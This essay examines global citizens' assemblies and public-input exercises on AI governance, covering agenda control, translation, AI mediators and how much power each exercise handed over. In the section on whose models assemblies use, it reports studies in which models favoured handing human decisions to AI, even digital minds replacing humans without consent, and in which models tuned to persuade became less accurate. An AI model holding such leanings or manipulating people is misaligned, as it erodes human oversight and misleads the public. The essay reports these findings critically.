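Deliberation seems to make cycles less likely. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared how participants in deliberative polls ranked options before and after their discussions. Cycles can't occur if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes an option less the farther it is from her favourite. On a line running from the ban through the moratorium to no commitment, the first two groups in the example have single-peaked preferences, but the third doesn't because it ranks the moratorium last. If discussion led that group to prefer the moratorium to the ban, the moratorium would beat both other options regardless of the order of the votes.

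The researchers measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, that share is two thirds, the lowest possible with three options. In the polls, the share rose after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned most. Participants did not generally agree more about what to do. According to List and colleagues, discussion can instead help people agree on what they are choosing between, such as cheap and clean energy.

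AI is now a prominent issue, so the improvement might be small. Participants in those polls could also question competing experts, which members of the first global assembly had little chance to do.

### Who set the question in 2021

The Central Circle, a group of ten people representing the founding organizations, had the power to choose the assembly's subject and raise the money. Curato and colleagues report that six of the ten were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, while 85% of the assembly's members came from outside the rich countries. A panel of nine experts, the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, advised on the wording of the question, the information booklet and the choice of witnesses. The members joined after this work was done, so they could decide how to answer the question but had no say in choosing it.

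The question was broad enough to allow almost any answer. The committee later narrowed the scope by focusing on what people could do in the next five years instead of the next twenty. It set aside degrowth, the idea that rich economies should stop growing or shrink, and chose milder topics such as reducing overconsumption. The booklet drew mainly on UN bodies and the big international scientific assessments, and proposed changes within the existing economic system.

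Curato and colleagues conjecture that the committee's framing partly explains why members offered no radical criticism of the economic system. Climate denial was also absent, but there is good reason to leave it out of a scientific briefing because it is false. Degrowth is different because whether rich economies should keep growing is partly a question of values, and people convene assemblies to discuss such questions.

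An organizer could influence an assembly on AI through the same choice of time horizon. Members asked about the next five years will probably see little need for anything permanent. If they are asked instead how humanity can survive the next thousand years, a temporary rule will look reckless. Neither question is obviously biased, and an organizer could choose either in good faith.

### Evidence that members could hardly question

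The committee also helped choose the eighteen witnesses, five of whom sat on the committee. Most testimony was recorded on video so that members with poor internet connections could watch when they were able to, but this left members few chances to question the speakers. They had one live session with two experts, and according to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide, the committee also answered their questions throughout. In the small groups, however, there was often nobody to ask. One member wanted to know why a politician from the Cook Islands had spoken only about women artisans. The facilitator wasn't supposed to answer, so the discussion went no further.

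The timing of the evidence also mattered. Members approved a first version of their declaration by 30 October, in time for the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Only eight of the 18 testimonies date from before then. Members could still amend the declaration in December, but the organizers had already presented the first version to the world.

In one of those eight early testimonies, Jojo Mehta, who runs the Stop Ecocide Foundation, spoke about making ecocide, the mass destruction of nature, a crime. None of the other 17 testimonies was about ecocide. The proposal became one of the declaration's core recommendations, although Curato and colleagues observed that members hardly examined whether it would work or what it would mean in practice. Members might well have supported it even after hearing a critic, since it appeals to fairness and most of them had seen environmental damage for themselves.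 But the example suggests that one sympathetic witness and a tight deadline may be enough for an organizer to get a particular permanent rule adopted.

Many members treated the facilitators as teachers, so some meetings resembled a recitation in which each person answered in turn and received praise. Facilitators spent much of some sessions reading the booklet aloud because members had not had time to prepare. One facilitator complained that people paraphrased the text when asked what they thought. A member from central Africa said they trusted only the experts and facilitators and would not accept an answer from anyone else in the group.

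Politeness also discouraged argument. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to mention a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member. Members did have some real disagreements, such as over how fast to phase out coal. Overall, though, they learned a great deal but challenged very little. That is a reasonable result for a first course on climate change, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent rule, because agreement is weak evidence of considered judgment when people believe they are there to learn the right answer.

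Curato and colleagues drew on surveys, direct observation, a sample of transcripts and interviews. Response rates to the six surveys ranged from 27% to 96%. They report 48 interviews in the main text but 63 in the appendix, and 13 of the 63 were with members. They sought out members living in hard conditions and often interviewed them many months after the assembly had ended. So the interviews are good evidence that these problems occurred, but not of how common they were.

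The evaluators were also close to the organizers. Nicole Curato, one of the evaluators, chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner. Another evaluator took notes in a discussion group. Somebody complained to the university that Curato's two roles were a conflict of interest, but an external assessor found no prima facie case. People with such ties are more likely to overlook faults than to invent them, so the evaluation's criticisms are more believable than its praise.

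### Deliberating through an interpreter

The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% of them needed a translator. English was the exchange language. The organizers wrote the scripts in English, most of the experts' material was in English, and anyone who wanted to be a host, facilitator or notetaker had to speak it.

Two members who shared no language therefore depended on two translations, one into English and one out of it. The community host usually interpreted or found somebody who could. Some interpreters were excellent, but others struggled with technical terms or reduced a long personal story to a sentence because time was short. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving opinions that member had not expressed, which hardly anybody else in the group could have caught.

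English speakers seemed more confident to other members and appeared to dominate discussion. On 16 November, facilitators asked members to compare their declaration with the results of the Glasgow conference, using a machine-translated spreadsheet. The clearest complaint came from an English speaker, who had read about the conference in the English-language press for days and pointed out that others in the group were seeing the results for the first time. The facilitator gave everyone more time.

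Hosts had great influence over a member's experience. The host who recruited a member and interpreted for them might also explain the booklet and hand over the $600 stipend. Hosts also translated the evaluators' surveys for about 60% of participants. Most seem to have been devoted to their members. One bought a member new clothes for the first meeting, and another supplied vitamins. But Curato and colleagues heard of isolated cases of members not receiving money the assembly owed them. There was no independent board to take complaints, and a member who suspected a host of misinterpreting would have needed that host to translate the complaint.

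Attending was also much harder for some members than for others. Some joined from home on a laptop, while others borrowed generators or travelled to a town with electricity. One woman in South America rode a motorbike 12 kilometres to meet her host and interpreter, then rode back to work a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a central African conflict zone asked the interpreter to come to them because going out would have broken the curfew. The organizers ran small groups in at least ten time slots, generally in the late afternoon or evening. The plenary began at 12:00 UTC on Saturdays (5:30 p.m. in Delhi and 8 p.m. in Beijing).

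These obstacles affected what members could contribute even when they attended. A farmer who has slept four hours and whose connection fails twice may hear most of a session but miss the group's agreement on a sentence of the declaration. She would still be counted as present, and the declaration would be issued in her name.

### When the translation has to last

A bad translation does more damage in a fixed text than in a conversation, where someone can ask what the speaker meant. The damage grows the longer the text lasts.

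The Treaty of Waitangi is the classic case of an agreement that differs between its two languages. A missionary and his son translated it into Māori overnight in February 1840. In the English version, the chiefs gave the British Crown sovereignty over New Zealand. The Māori version gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, a newer word closer to "governorship", and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands and treasures. More than 500 chiefs signed the treaty, nearly all of them in Māori. New Zealand set up a tribunal in 1975 to work out what the two texts mean together, and in 2014 it concluded that the chiefs who first signed had not given up their sovereignty.

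Even carefully drafted treaties can have this problem. The English version of the statute of the International Court of Justice refers to emergency measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice. The French version uses *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The statute dates from 1945, but the court did not rule until 2001 that its emergency orders are binding. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the language versions of a treaty normally have equal authority. If they conflict and the ordinary rules of interpretation don't help, interpreters must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose.

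The wording of the 2021 question also varied within a single language. According to the Global Assembly's guide, the members deliberated on how humanity "should" address the crisis, but the facilitators' script asked how it "can". This mattered little for a declaration that nobody had to obey, but a similar difference in a binding rule could determine whether AI companies were required to act or merely allowed to.

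Small translation errors also add up. Suppose an interpreter preserves a fine distinction, such as the one between "ought" and "must", 95% of the time. The distinction would then survive two independent translations about 90% of the time. If a charter depended on twenty such distinctions, all twenty would survive both translations about 13% of the time.

Courts and parliaments can repair these errors because living people hear arguments about the meaning and can amend the text. An AI system like the hypothetical one in *AGI and Lock-in* might have only the founders' records to go by. For an assembly run like the one in 2021, those records would include English notes of interpreters' summaries of what members said. In 2021, editors then sorted the notes into what the guide calls "distinct streams of consensus". Even if the system followed the records perfectly, it might carry out something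 a notetaker had misunderstood at the end of a three-hour call.

The obvious precautions are to keep every recording in the original language, let speakers of each language debate the final text among themselves, and have new translators put each version back into English before anyone votes. These would catch many mistakes, but they can't settle what the words will mean to people in 300 years, which is another reason to let later generations amend the text.

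### What an AI mediator can do

AI might solve some of these problems. A good translation system would let members speak directly to each other, with less risk of a host's opinions being inserted. Members could also replay a speech they had misunderstood. Curato and colleagues suggest using such tools for literal translation, with human interpreters to supply the context. They also warn against expecting too much from technology, since many people joining from a phone in 2021 could not use the digital whiteboard.

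AI can also draft common texts. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that fair discussion gives decisions their legitimacy. It works like this:

1. Each person in a small group writes down an opinion on a question.
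2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a draft.
5. The participants criticize it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of dissenters' views while keeping to the majority's position. These results were impressive for a 2024 system, but the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also didn't check whether anybody's claims were true, so an assembly that relied on it could agree on a text based on a mistake.

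Such a system can also hide agenda control. If the predicted rankings form a cycle, the voting rule will normally still select a draft, and members may never learn that most of them preferred a different one. By choosing the rule, the designers have then influenced in advance which draft wins, as a chair could by controlling the agenda.

In much larger consultations, summaries can also obscure minority concerns. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might fold those 200 into a vague category such as "community impact", or omit them. Weinberg also argues that summaries make people sound more united than they are and tend to adopt the framing of whoever speaks the majority language. Human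 editors may be tempted to do the same, and nobody can reread 10,000 comments to check. Still, AI has made such large exercises practical. The city of Fort Collins in Colorado used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

AI can also run the meetings. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) reports that forums on Stanford's AI-assisted platform changed participants' opinions and increased their trust in democratic processes. Deliberative polls with human moderators also change opinions, so the discussion may matter more than the software. The collection criticizes a more radical use of AI, which is to simulate citizens instead of consulting them. Simulated citizens can't authorize anything, so using them to approve a permanent rule would be absurd.

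### Whose models

A slight bias in an assembly's software is a minor problem when the topic is housing but a more serious one when it is AI, because the companies that make the software are among the parties the assembly might restrict.

The models' values are a problem even if no company interferes. The *Economist* investigation that Landemore cites also found that models tend to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world. A draft could therefore sound like a compromise among all the members while reflecting the values of what she calls "one narrow cultural corner".

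Using models from several countries might not help much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reviews evidence that language models answer moral questions more like people in Western countries than like anyone else, and concludes that American values persist in Chinese models too. The models do differ on politics. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that Chinese models were harsher on people whom China regards as dissidents, while Western models favoured figures associated with human rights. So a mixed team of models might share one set of moral assumptions and still disagree about politics. The language of the prompt also affected the answers, so two assembly members who asked the same question in different languages might receive different answers.

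Models' answers also lean a particular way on the assembly's own subject. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the answers of models such as GPT-4 are far more optimistic than people's about the creation of human-level AI. The paper's suggestion that constant gentle optimism could slowly change public opinion is speculation. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that models' answers generally accepted humans handing decisions over to AI if the welfare gains were large enough. The answers also seemed fairly favorable to digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent. This was a two-week exploratory test that cost less than $20, so the findings may not hold up. If they do, it would be hard to treat these models as neutral secretaries for an assembly deciding how much control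 humans should permanently keep.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious danger than a model's leaning. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to individuals. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Assembly members can't see a model's training or its hidden instructions, so whoever controls them could influence all 100 members at once, each in a private conversation.

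Landemore mentions tools for examining what inside a model causes its answers, but thinks legitimacy depends on reasons that people can assess for themselves. Weinberg would have public bodies and foundations fund open-source platforms that anyone can audit. He would also bar any summarizing tool that loses dissenting views more often than human editors do. An assembly on AI could apply that test to its own proceedings by having several models and a team of human editors summarize the same transcripts, then letting the members compare the summaries. The drafting should not use a model from the company with the most at stake.

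### Taking the agenda away from the organizers

Curato and colleagues want members and local partners to share in setting the agenda, but don't specify how. Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, has a workable model. Since 2019 a standing council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, has picked the topics, and separate citizens' assemblies have deliberated on them. One group therefore writes the question and another answers it, and neither is made up of campaigners.

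A global version could begin with one assembly that drafts the question, the list of options and the order of votes. A second assembly, with the right to add options, could then decide. This would roughly double the cost, and members would still depend on experts, since people new to AI need help even to know what the options are. But it would make it much harder for an organizer to leave the option of "no commitment" off the ballot.

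An assembly needs to hear evidence from opposing sides. Courts don't let one committee choose all the witnesses and supply five of them itself. For each proposed rule, one team could argue for it and another against it, each picking its own witnesses and writing a reply to the other's briefing. Members would question both teams and could call witnesses neither team wanted, which is important because opponents often share assumptions. An American AI company and a Chinese one, for example, might disagree about every detail of a treaty but both assume that somebody should build the technology.

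Members would also need practice in scrutinizing evidence. Some citizens' juries hold training sessions for this before they hear any evidence, and Curato and colleagues suggest giving each small group a researcher who can look up answers. Members who have already caught one expert in an error are less likely to accept what the next one says without question.

Members should also control the last stage, when someone turns their words into a text. Weinberg proposes returning every AI-generated summary to the participants for correction before it reaches anyone in power. The same rule should apply to summaries written by human editors, and members should be able to see which of their statements led to which clause.

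Reliance on donors can undo all of these protections. The founders of the 2021 assembly raised funds through their existing relationships with donors, and organizers who hope for another grant have a reason to avoid questions that would annoy the last donor. The problem is worse in AI, where companies have sponsored several public consultations about their own products. Donors could pay into a common fund before anyone knows the question, with no right to withdraw the money or see drafts early. A compulsory levy on AI companies, spent by an independent body, would be better still, because the companies would have no more say over the assembly than taxpayers have over judges.

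## What authority past global and AI deliberations had in practice

A fairly worded question and independent funding would make an assembly's recommendations more trustworthy, but someone in power would still have to act on them. Organizers have now run enough deliberations on climate, food and AI to give some idea of how often that happens.

### A scale for handing over power

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out the Democracy Levels, a scale for comparing such exercises. The idea comes from the levels that engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does by itself. The scale starts from a company, ministry or other body that can decide something alone, and measures how much of the decision it hands over to a public process. Suppose a company needs rules on how far its AI may go in persuading people. It could work at any of six levels:

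- Level 0: The company writes the rules itself.
- Level 1: It asks the public for recommendations when it wants them, on a question it has chosen, and interprets the answers as it likes.
- Level 2: The public process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them, using a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand.
- Level 3: The rules are binding and the company has no veto, although a procedure agreed in advance may find that a rule can't be implemented.
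- Level 4: The company commits itself to holding a binding process whenever some condition occurs, such as the planned release of a new model.
- Level 5: Public processes also control when and how these decisions happen, within a system of checks and balances.

A higher level isn't always better, because giving more power to badly informed or unrepresentative participants commits everyone to a poor decision. The 2021 climate assembly would have been a bad candidate for Level 3 because its members hardly questioned their briefings.

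The levels also do little to define how long a decision lasts. A Level 3 decision could bind a company for two years, until a model passes some test, or in principle forever. But a permanent rule fits badly with Level 5, where the public is supposed to control when it revisits a decision.

### The 2021 declaration and the Glasgow summit

Nobody with power over climate policy commissioned the 2021 assembly. The civil-society groups that ran it wanted to build citizen power independent of institutions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). They held that governments and funders should have "absolutely no influence over the process". *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers didn't seek formal endorsement from the UN climate convention, partly because an official mandate might have come with preset questions.

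The assembly's organizers hoped that advocacy and press coverage would push governments and businesses to act on the members' proposals, that artists would spread the idea to a wider public, and that the assembly itself would demonstrate a new way of governing. One organizer called it "a new operating system for global governance". The team called connecting with the UN climate talks "docking", as when two spacecraft join. They set up an advisory group with people from the UN climate convention, the British government and the Scottish Government.

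The members produced the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Besides proposing to make ecocide a crime, it calls for citizens to help enforce the Paris Agreement. The organizers presented it in Glasgow at events held alongside the official negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, conference president Alok Sharma and Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, praised the assembly.

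But neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations. De Pryck and colleagues found no sign of a concrete effect, such as a group of states taking up the declaration, a new agenda item or a conference decision.

Timing explains some of this. One organizer admitted to the researchers that the team had announced the declaration on the first day of the conference, when much of the negotiating was already over. The text was also too general to be much use to a negotiator. During the drafting, the organizers debated whether to encourage members to discuss coal and other fossil fuels, which they expected to be a major issue in Glasgow. They decided against it on principle, because they didn't want to steer the members, but this made the declaration easier to ignore.

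The public could hardly pressure governments, because few people had heard of the assembly. De Pryck and colleagues found 56 English-language online articles about it published over more than two years, only 18 of them in Global South media. Its Twitter account had 2,225 followers. Even many climate campaign groups didn't know it existed.

At the start, about 70% of the members expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, but after the conference only a little over half did. One member called the declaration "just one more great declaration of intent". The organizers later acknowledged that they had raised expectations too high, and they increasingly described the assembly as a prototype. It worked as a prototype, since it showed that a hundred people without a common language could deliberate for eleven weeks and agree on a text.

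Conway-Lamb and colleagues think the organizers kept too much distance from the institutions they wanted to influence. Some distance can keep an assembly from serving a government, but too much leaves nobody obliged to listen. They suggest that a future assembly take up items already on an institution's agenda, schedule its meetings around the institution's calendar, and exchange ideas with it. They also doubt that the annual UN climate conference is the best place to seek influence, because many important climate decisions are now made at the national level.

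This diagnosis is plausible, but the two studies share their authors and much of their data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Better timing would probably have helped only a little. World Wide Views, a series of one-day national debates, involved 10,000 people in 76 countries before the 2015 Paris climate conference, but De Pryck and colleagues report that transnational mini-publics of this kind have had little direct effect on policy.

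### A government sponsor in 2026

The organizers worked much more closely with a government on the second assembly. They launched their coalition in New York in 2024 with support from the Government of Brazil, the Wellcome Trust and the campaign network Avaaz, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *COP30* (2025). Brazil was to host COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference, in Belém.

On 20 November 2025, during that conference, the Brazilian presidency launched a Citizens' Track linking local assemblies around the world to a permanent global one. The press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025) promised citizens "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy". The actual commitment was smaller, with a Brazilian official confirming that the findings would go before the UN's mid-year climate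 meeting in Bonn. The launch event listing, *People in the Lead* (Global Citizens' Assembly), also mentions an invitation to report back at COP31, the following year's conference.

An invitation to report gives an assembly a hearing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reply. As holder of the conference presidency, Brazil could offer little more than access to the people who make the decisions, because it had no authority of its own over global food policy. The presidency steers the negotiations for about a year and can't commit the governments that come after it, and the conference normally decides by consensus among nearly 200 parties.

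The members were asked what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. They answered with 22 calls to action. Rich Wilson, whose Iswe Foundation helped organize the assembly, describes several of them in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). The members wanted to protect forests, phase down industrial animal farming, and have at least three quarters of farm subsidies reward sustainable practice instead of volume. They rejected the idea that shoppers should carry the burden of change.

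Wilson, an organizer with an interest in the assembly's success, reports that every call passed with at least 85% support, or at least 90 of the 105 members if everyone voted. He also reports that support for the position on forests and animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, including among people from livestock farming communities.

If the final vote and the 29-point rise measure support for the same thing, between 56% and 71% of members favoured the position at the start. Deliberation would then have turned a majority into a near-consensus, a smaller change than a reversal of opinion. Without a comparison group that didn't attend, it is hard to separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials. Wilson writes that nobody engineered the shift, and he may be right, but a slanted briefing can change people's views without anyone intending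 it.

Mehr Demokratie reports that the organizers shared the results with journalists, scientists and policymakers at London Climate Action Week in June 2026. COP31 followed in Turkey in November and began with a day on food, agriculture and health. Gustin (2026) reports in *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* that the summit ended without an agreement on the subject, although advocates saw some positive signs and hope for more at the next conference, in Ethiopia.

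No government or UN body appears to have officially responded to the 22 calls by early December 2026. A few months is a short time in climate diplomacy, and some of the ideas may still end up in a national farm bill. But Brazil supported the process, and a government can sponsor an assembly without accepting any of its calls.

Wilson writes that he cares less about what happens to each proposal than about the proof that ordinary people can handle such a complicated subject. The assembly is decent evidence that they can, but competence alone doesn't give anyone authority.

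### Company forums and surveys

AI companies have an advantage over the climate organizers because they control the products they ask about. A company that liked a recommendation about its chatbot could adopt it without persuading any government.

The companies and their partners have recruited participants in different ways. Unlike a civic lottery, a survey panel draws only on people who have signed up to answer questions, usually for money. A user survey reaches only people who already use the product, so a survey of chatbot users leaves out people who refuse to use AI, who may have the strongest objections to it.

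Meta's Community Forums are the company exercises closest to a mini-public. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used samples meant to represent each country's public, and participants discussed the issues in small groups. After a 2022 forum on virtual reality, they held one on generative AI in October 2023, where 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that acted like humans or drew on past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

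A year later, nearly 1,000 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should personalize what they do and interact with people. In 2025, Stanford brought several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, into a joint forum on agents with members of the public in the United States and India.

In each case the companies were free to decide what to do with the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* therefore puts Meta's forums on AI at Level 1. The questions were also about how products should behave once they exist. A participant who thought companies should stop building more capable systems could say so in a small group, but the final survey wasn't designed to measure support for stopping.

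In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in what it called Democratic Inputs to AI. It said from the start that it didn't intend the experiments to be binding, at least for the time being. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and one of the winners used online dialogues to draft policies on matters such as how a chatbot should handle medical advice. OpenAI then formed a team to work on public input.

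In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. OpenAI changed some passages as a result. The survey had more effect on OpenAI than the 2021 climate assembly had on any government. But the participants didn't deliberate with one another, and OpenAI chose which disagreements should lead to changes.

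The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, runs a regular series called Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries describe their hopes, fears and experiences with AI in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Frequent rounds can show how opinion changes, which a single assembly can't do. The results are useful as research, but nobody has committed to following them, and a short session with people recruited online is very different from a citizens' assembly.

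### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. A constitution here is a list of principles that a company uses in training. The model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of the principles. Then an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows a principle better, and the company uses those choices to train the model further.

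The public part worked as follows:

1. A survey company recruited a sample that roughly resembled the adult population of the United States.
2. Participants went to Polis, a website where people vote on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements of their own.
3. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted. It found two.
4. The researchers selected statements that had support in both groups, merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions for training.
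5. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on a constitution its own staff had written, then compared them.

Polis scores a statement by multiplying together its levels of support in the different groups, with a small adjustment when few people have voted. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If a statement has 95% support in the large group and 40% in the small one, its overall support is 84%, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If 70% of each group supports another statement, it scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The second statement ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it. The method therefore protects a minority from principles it dislikes, as a double majority does in a referendum, but only if the minority votes differently enough for the software to detect it.

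Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant voted on about 34 statements, or 3% of the total. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more.

The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test, including age, disability and religion. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively, while the other model tended to refuse.

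These results are good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model worse. They don't show that the model behaved as the participants hoped, because a bias score doesn't measure what a thousand people meant by their statements. The participants also never voted on the finished constitution. Each judged a small selection of separate statements, and the researchers decided how to combine and reword them.

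Anthropic used the public constitution to train a research model. It later used one of the constitution's principles, on respect for people with disabilities, in training a model it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* says the exercise arguably moved from Level 0 to Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the principles, and Level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding promise to adopt the result.

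Anthropic didn't continue in that direction. Its own staff wrote the January 2026 constitution for Claude, with some outside advice, which puts the document at Level 0 on this scale. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the constitution is a long essay that explains its reasons, and it is hard to see how people could compose one by voting on single sentences. But they could have deliberated on a draft or voted on its most contested choices. Anthropic says it expects to revise the document, so it has not presented the constitution as permanent.

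### The Citizens' Track on AI and two local assemblies

Campaigners are now trying to bring the Citizens' Track from climate policy into AI. Their white paper came out on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Davies, Wilson and two co-authors ask leaders to create "docking points", fixed places in the UN process where officials hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations. They also ask funders to pay for community assemblies and for the staff and systems that would link them to global meetings.

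The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes an accompanying collection of more than 80 public exercises on AI from the previous five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The average is about 2,500 people per exercise, so large consultations must account for many of the participants. The total is evidence of interest in AI, but it doesn't show how many participants affected a decision.

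The UN gave the campaign an official side event for its launch, and campaigners held a second one at the UN's Geneva headquarters two days later. The Swiss foreign ministry contributed seed funding. At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for how the next Global Dialogue could support a citizens' track, and in September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The supporters listed on its website are mostly non-profits, universities and networks, and include no national government or AI company. No UN body seems to have promised to respond to citizens' recommendations.

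Governments use the Global Dialogue to exchange views, and it can't make rules for AI companies, so even an official link to it would give a citizens' assembly little power. A formal right of reply would let the assembly influence only the discussion.

Local assemblies deal with smaller questions, and some have a clearer route to a decision. The government of Snohomish County, Washington, wanted to know how it should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Together they worked over 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. The county doesn't have to follow the recommendations, so this is Level 1. But it controls its own offices and could adopt any of the recommendations without another government's agreement.

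A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had a less powerful convener, a technical university. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 people met for four days in November 2025. The organizers had written to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 (2.5% of the 7,000) were willing to take part. The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work created by humans. They addressed some of the proposals to politicians, who had not promised to respond.

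In the questionnaire, 31% of respondents said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI, while only 7% chose international organizations and 27% didn't know. The respondents were a self-selected tenth of those invited, in a rich country proud of its democracy, so people in other countries might answer differently. Still, people who don't want an international body to take the lead on AI would be unlikely to accept one that made permanent rules for them.

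The members adopted the slogan "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. That wish would be hard to reconcile with a charter that AI systems enforced after the people who wrote it had died.

### How much power each exercise had

*Democratic AI is Possible* rates Meta's AI forums, Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms. The other entries in this table use the same definitions.

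| Exercise | Who took part | Recruitment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global climate assembly, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | Lottery of places, then of recruits | None, since the organizers had no power to hand over |
| Global food and climate assembly, 2026 | 105 people from 60 countries and territories | Lottery of places, then of recruits | 1 at most |
| Meta's forum on virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | National samples | 1 |
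| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | About 2,500 people in nine countries | National samples | 1 |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Survey quotas | Between 0 and 1 |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Survey | 1 |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people per round | Online recruitment | None, since no authority is involved |
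| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | Lottery among volunteers | None, since the university doesn't make policy |
| Snohomish County's assembly | 40 residents | Random selection | 1 |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Staff, with outside experts | Appointment | 0 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Appointed members | Appointment | 4 on individual posts, 1 on general policy |

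None of the public deliberations was binding. The Oversight Board is the only body in the table with binding power, and its members were never meant to represent the public. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up but can reject its advice on general policy.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, once offered its users more authority. From 2009, if a proposed change to its main policies attracted more than 7,000 comments, the company would hold a vote of all users, and the result would be binding if at least 30% of active users voted. These formal rules resembled Level 4. In 2012, the company proposed to abolish the votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them wanted to keep the system. But Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted. The company treated the vote as advice and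 abolished the system.

Only 0.07% of users voted, and the company could fairly say that so few had no right to decide for the rest. But the company had also chosen the turnout threshold, which no vote ever came near. The episode suggests two questions about any promise to obey an assembly: what would make the result binding, and who can cancel the promise? *Democratic AI is Possible* draws a similar distinction between an authority's public commitment to obey and its technical and legal ability to bind itself. A company can make the commitment in a press release, but binding itself might require a contract, a change to its charter or a law.

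No one asked these participants to approve something irreversible, either. Farm subsidies can change with the next budget, a company can retrain a chatbot, and a county can rewrite its AI policy. Past exercises therefore provide no direct evidence about how people chosen by lot would behave if their decision were final. They might take more care or refuse to decide at all.

An AI company could test binding authority at little risk by letting a randomly selected assembly settle one contested question about its models, such as when a chatbot may try to change a user's political views, and committing by contract to follow the answer for two years. Researchers could observe how members, lobbyists and the company behave when the decision is binding. If the decision turned out badly, the next assembly could reverse it.
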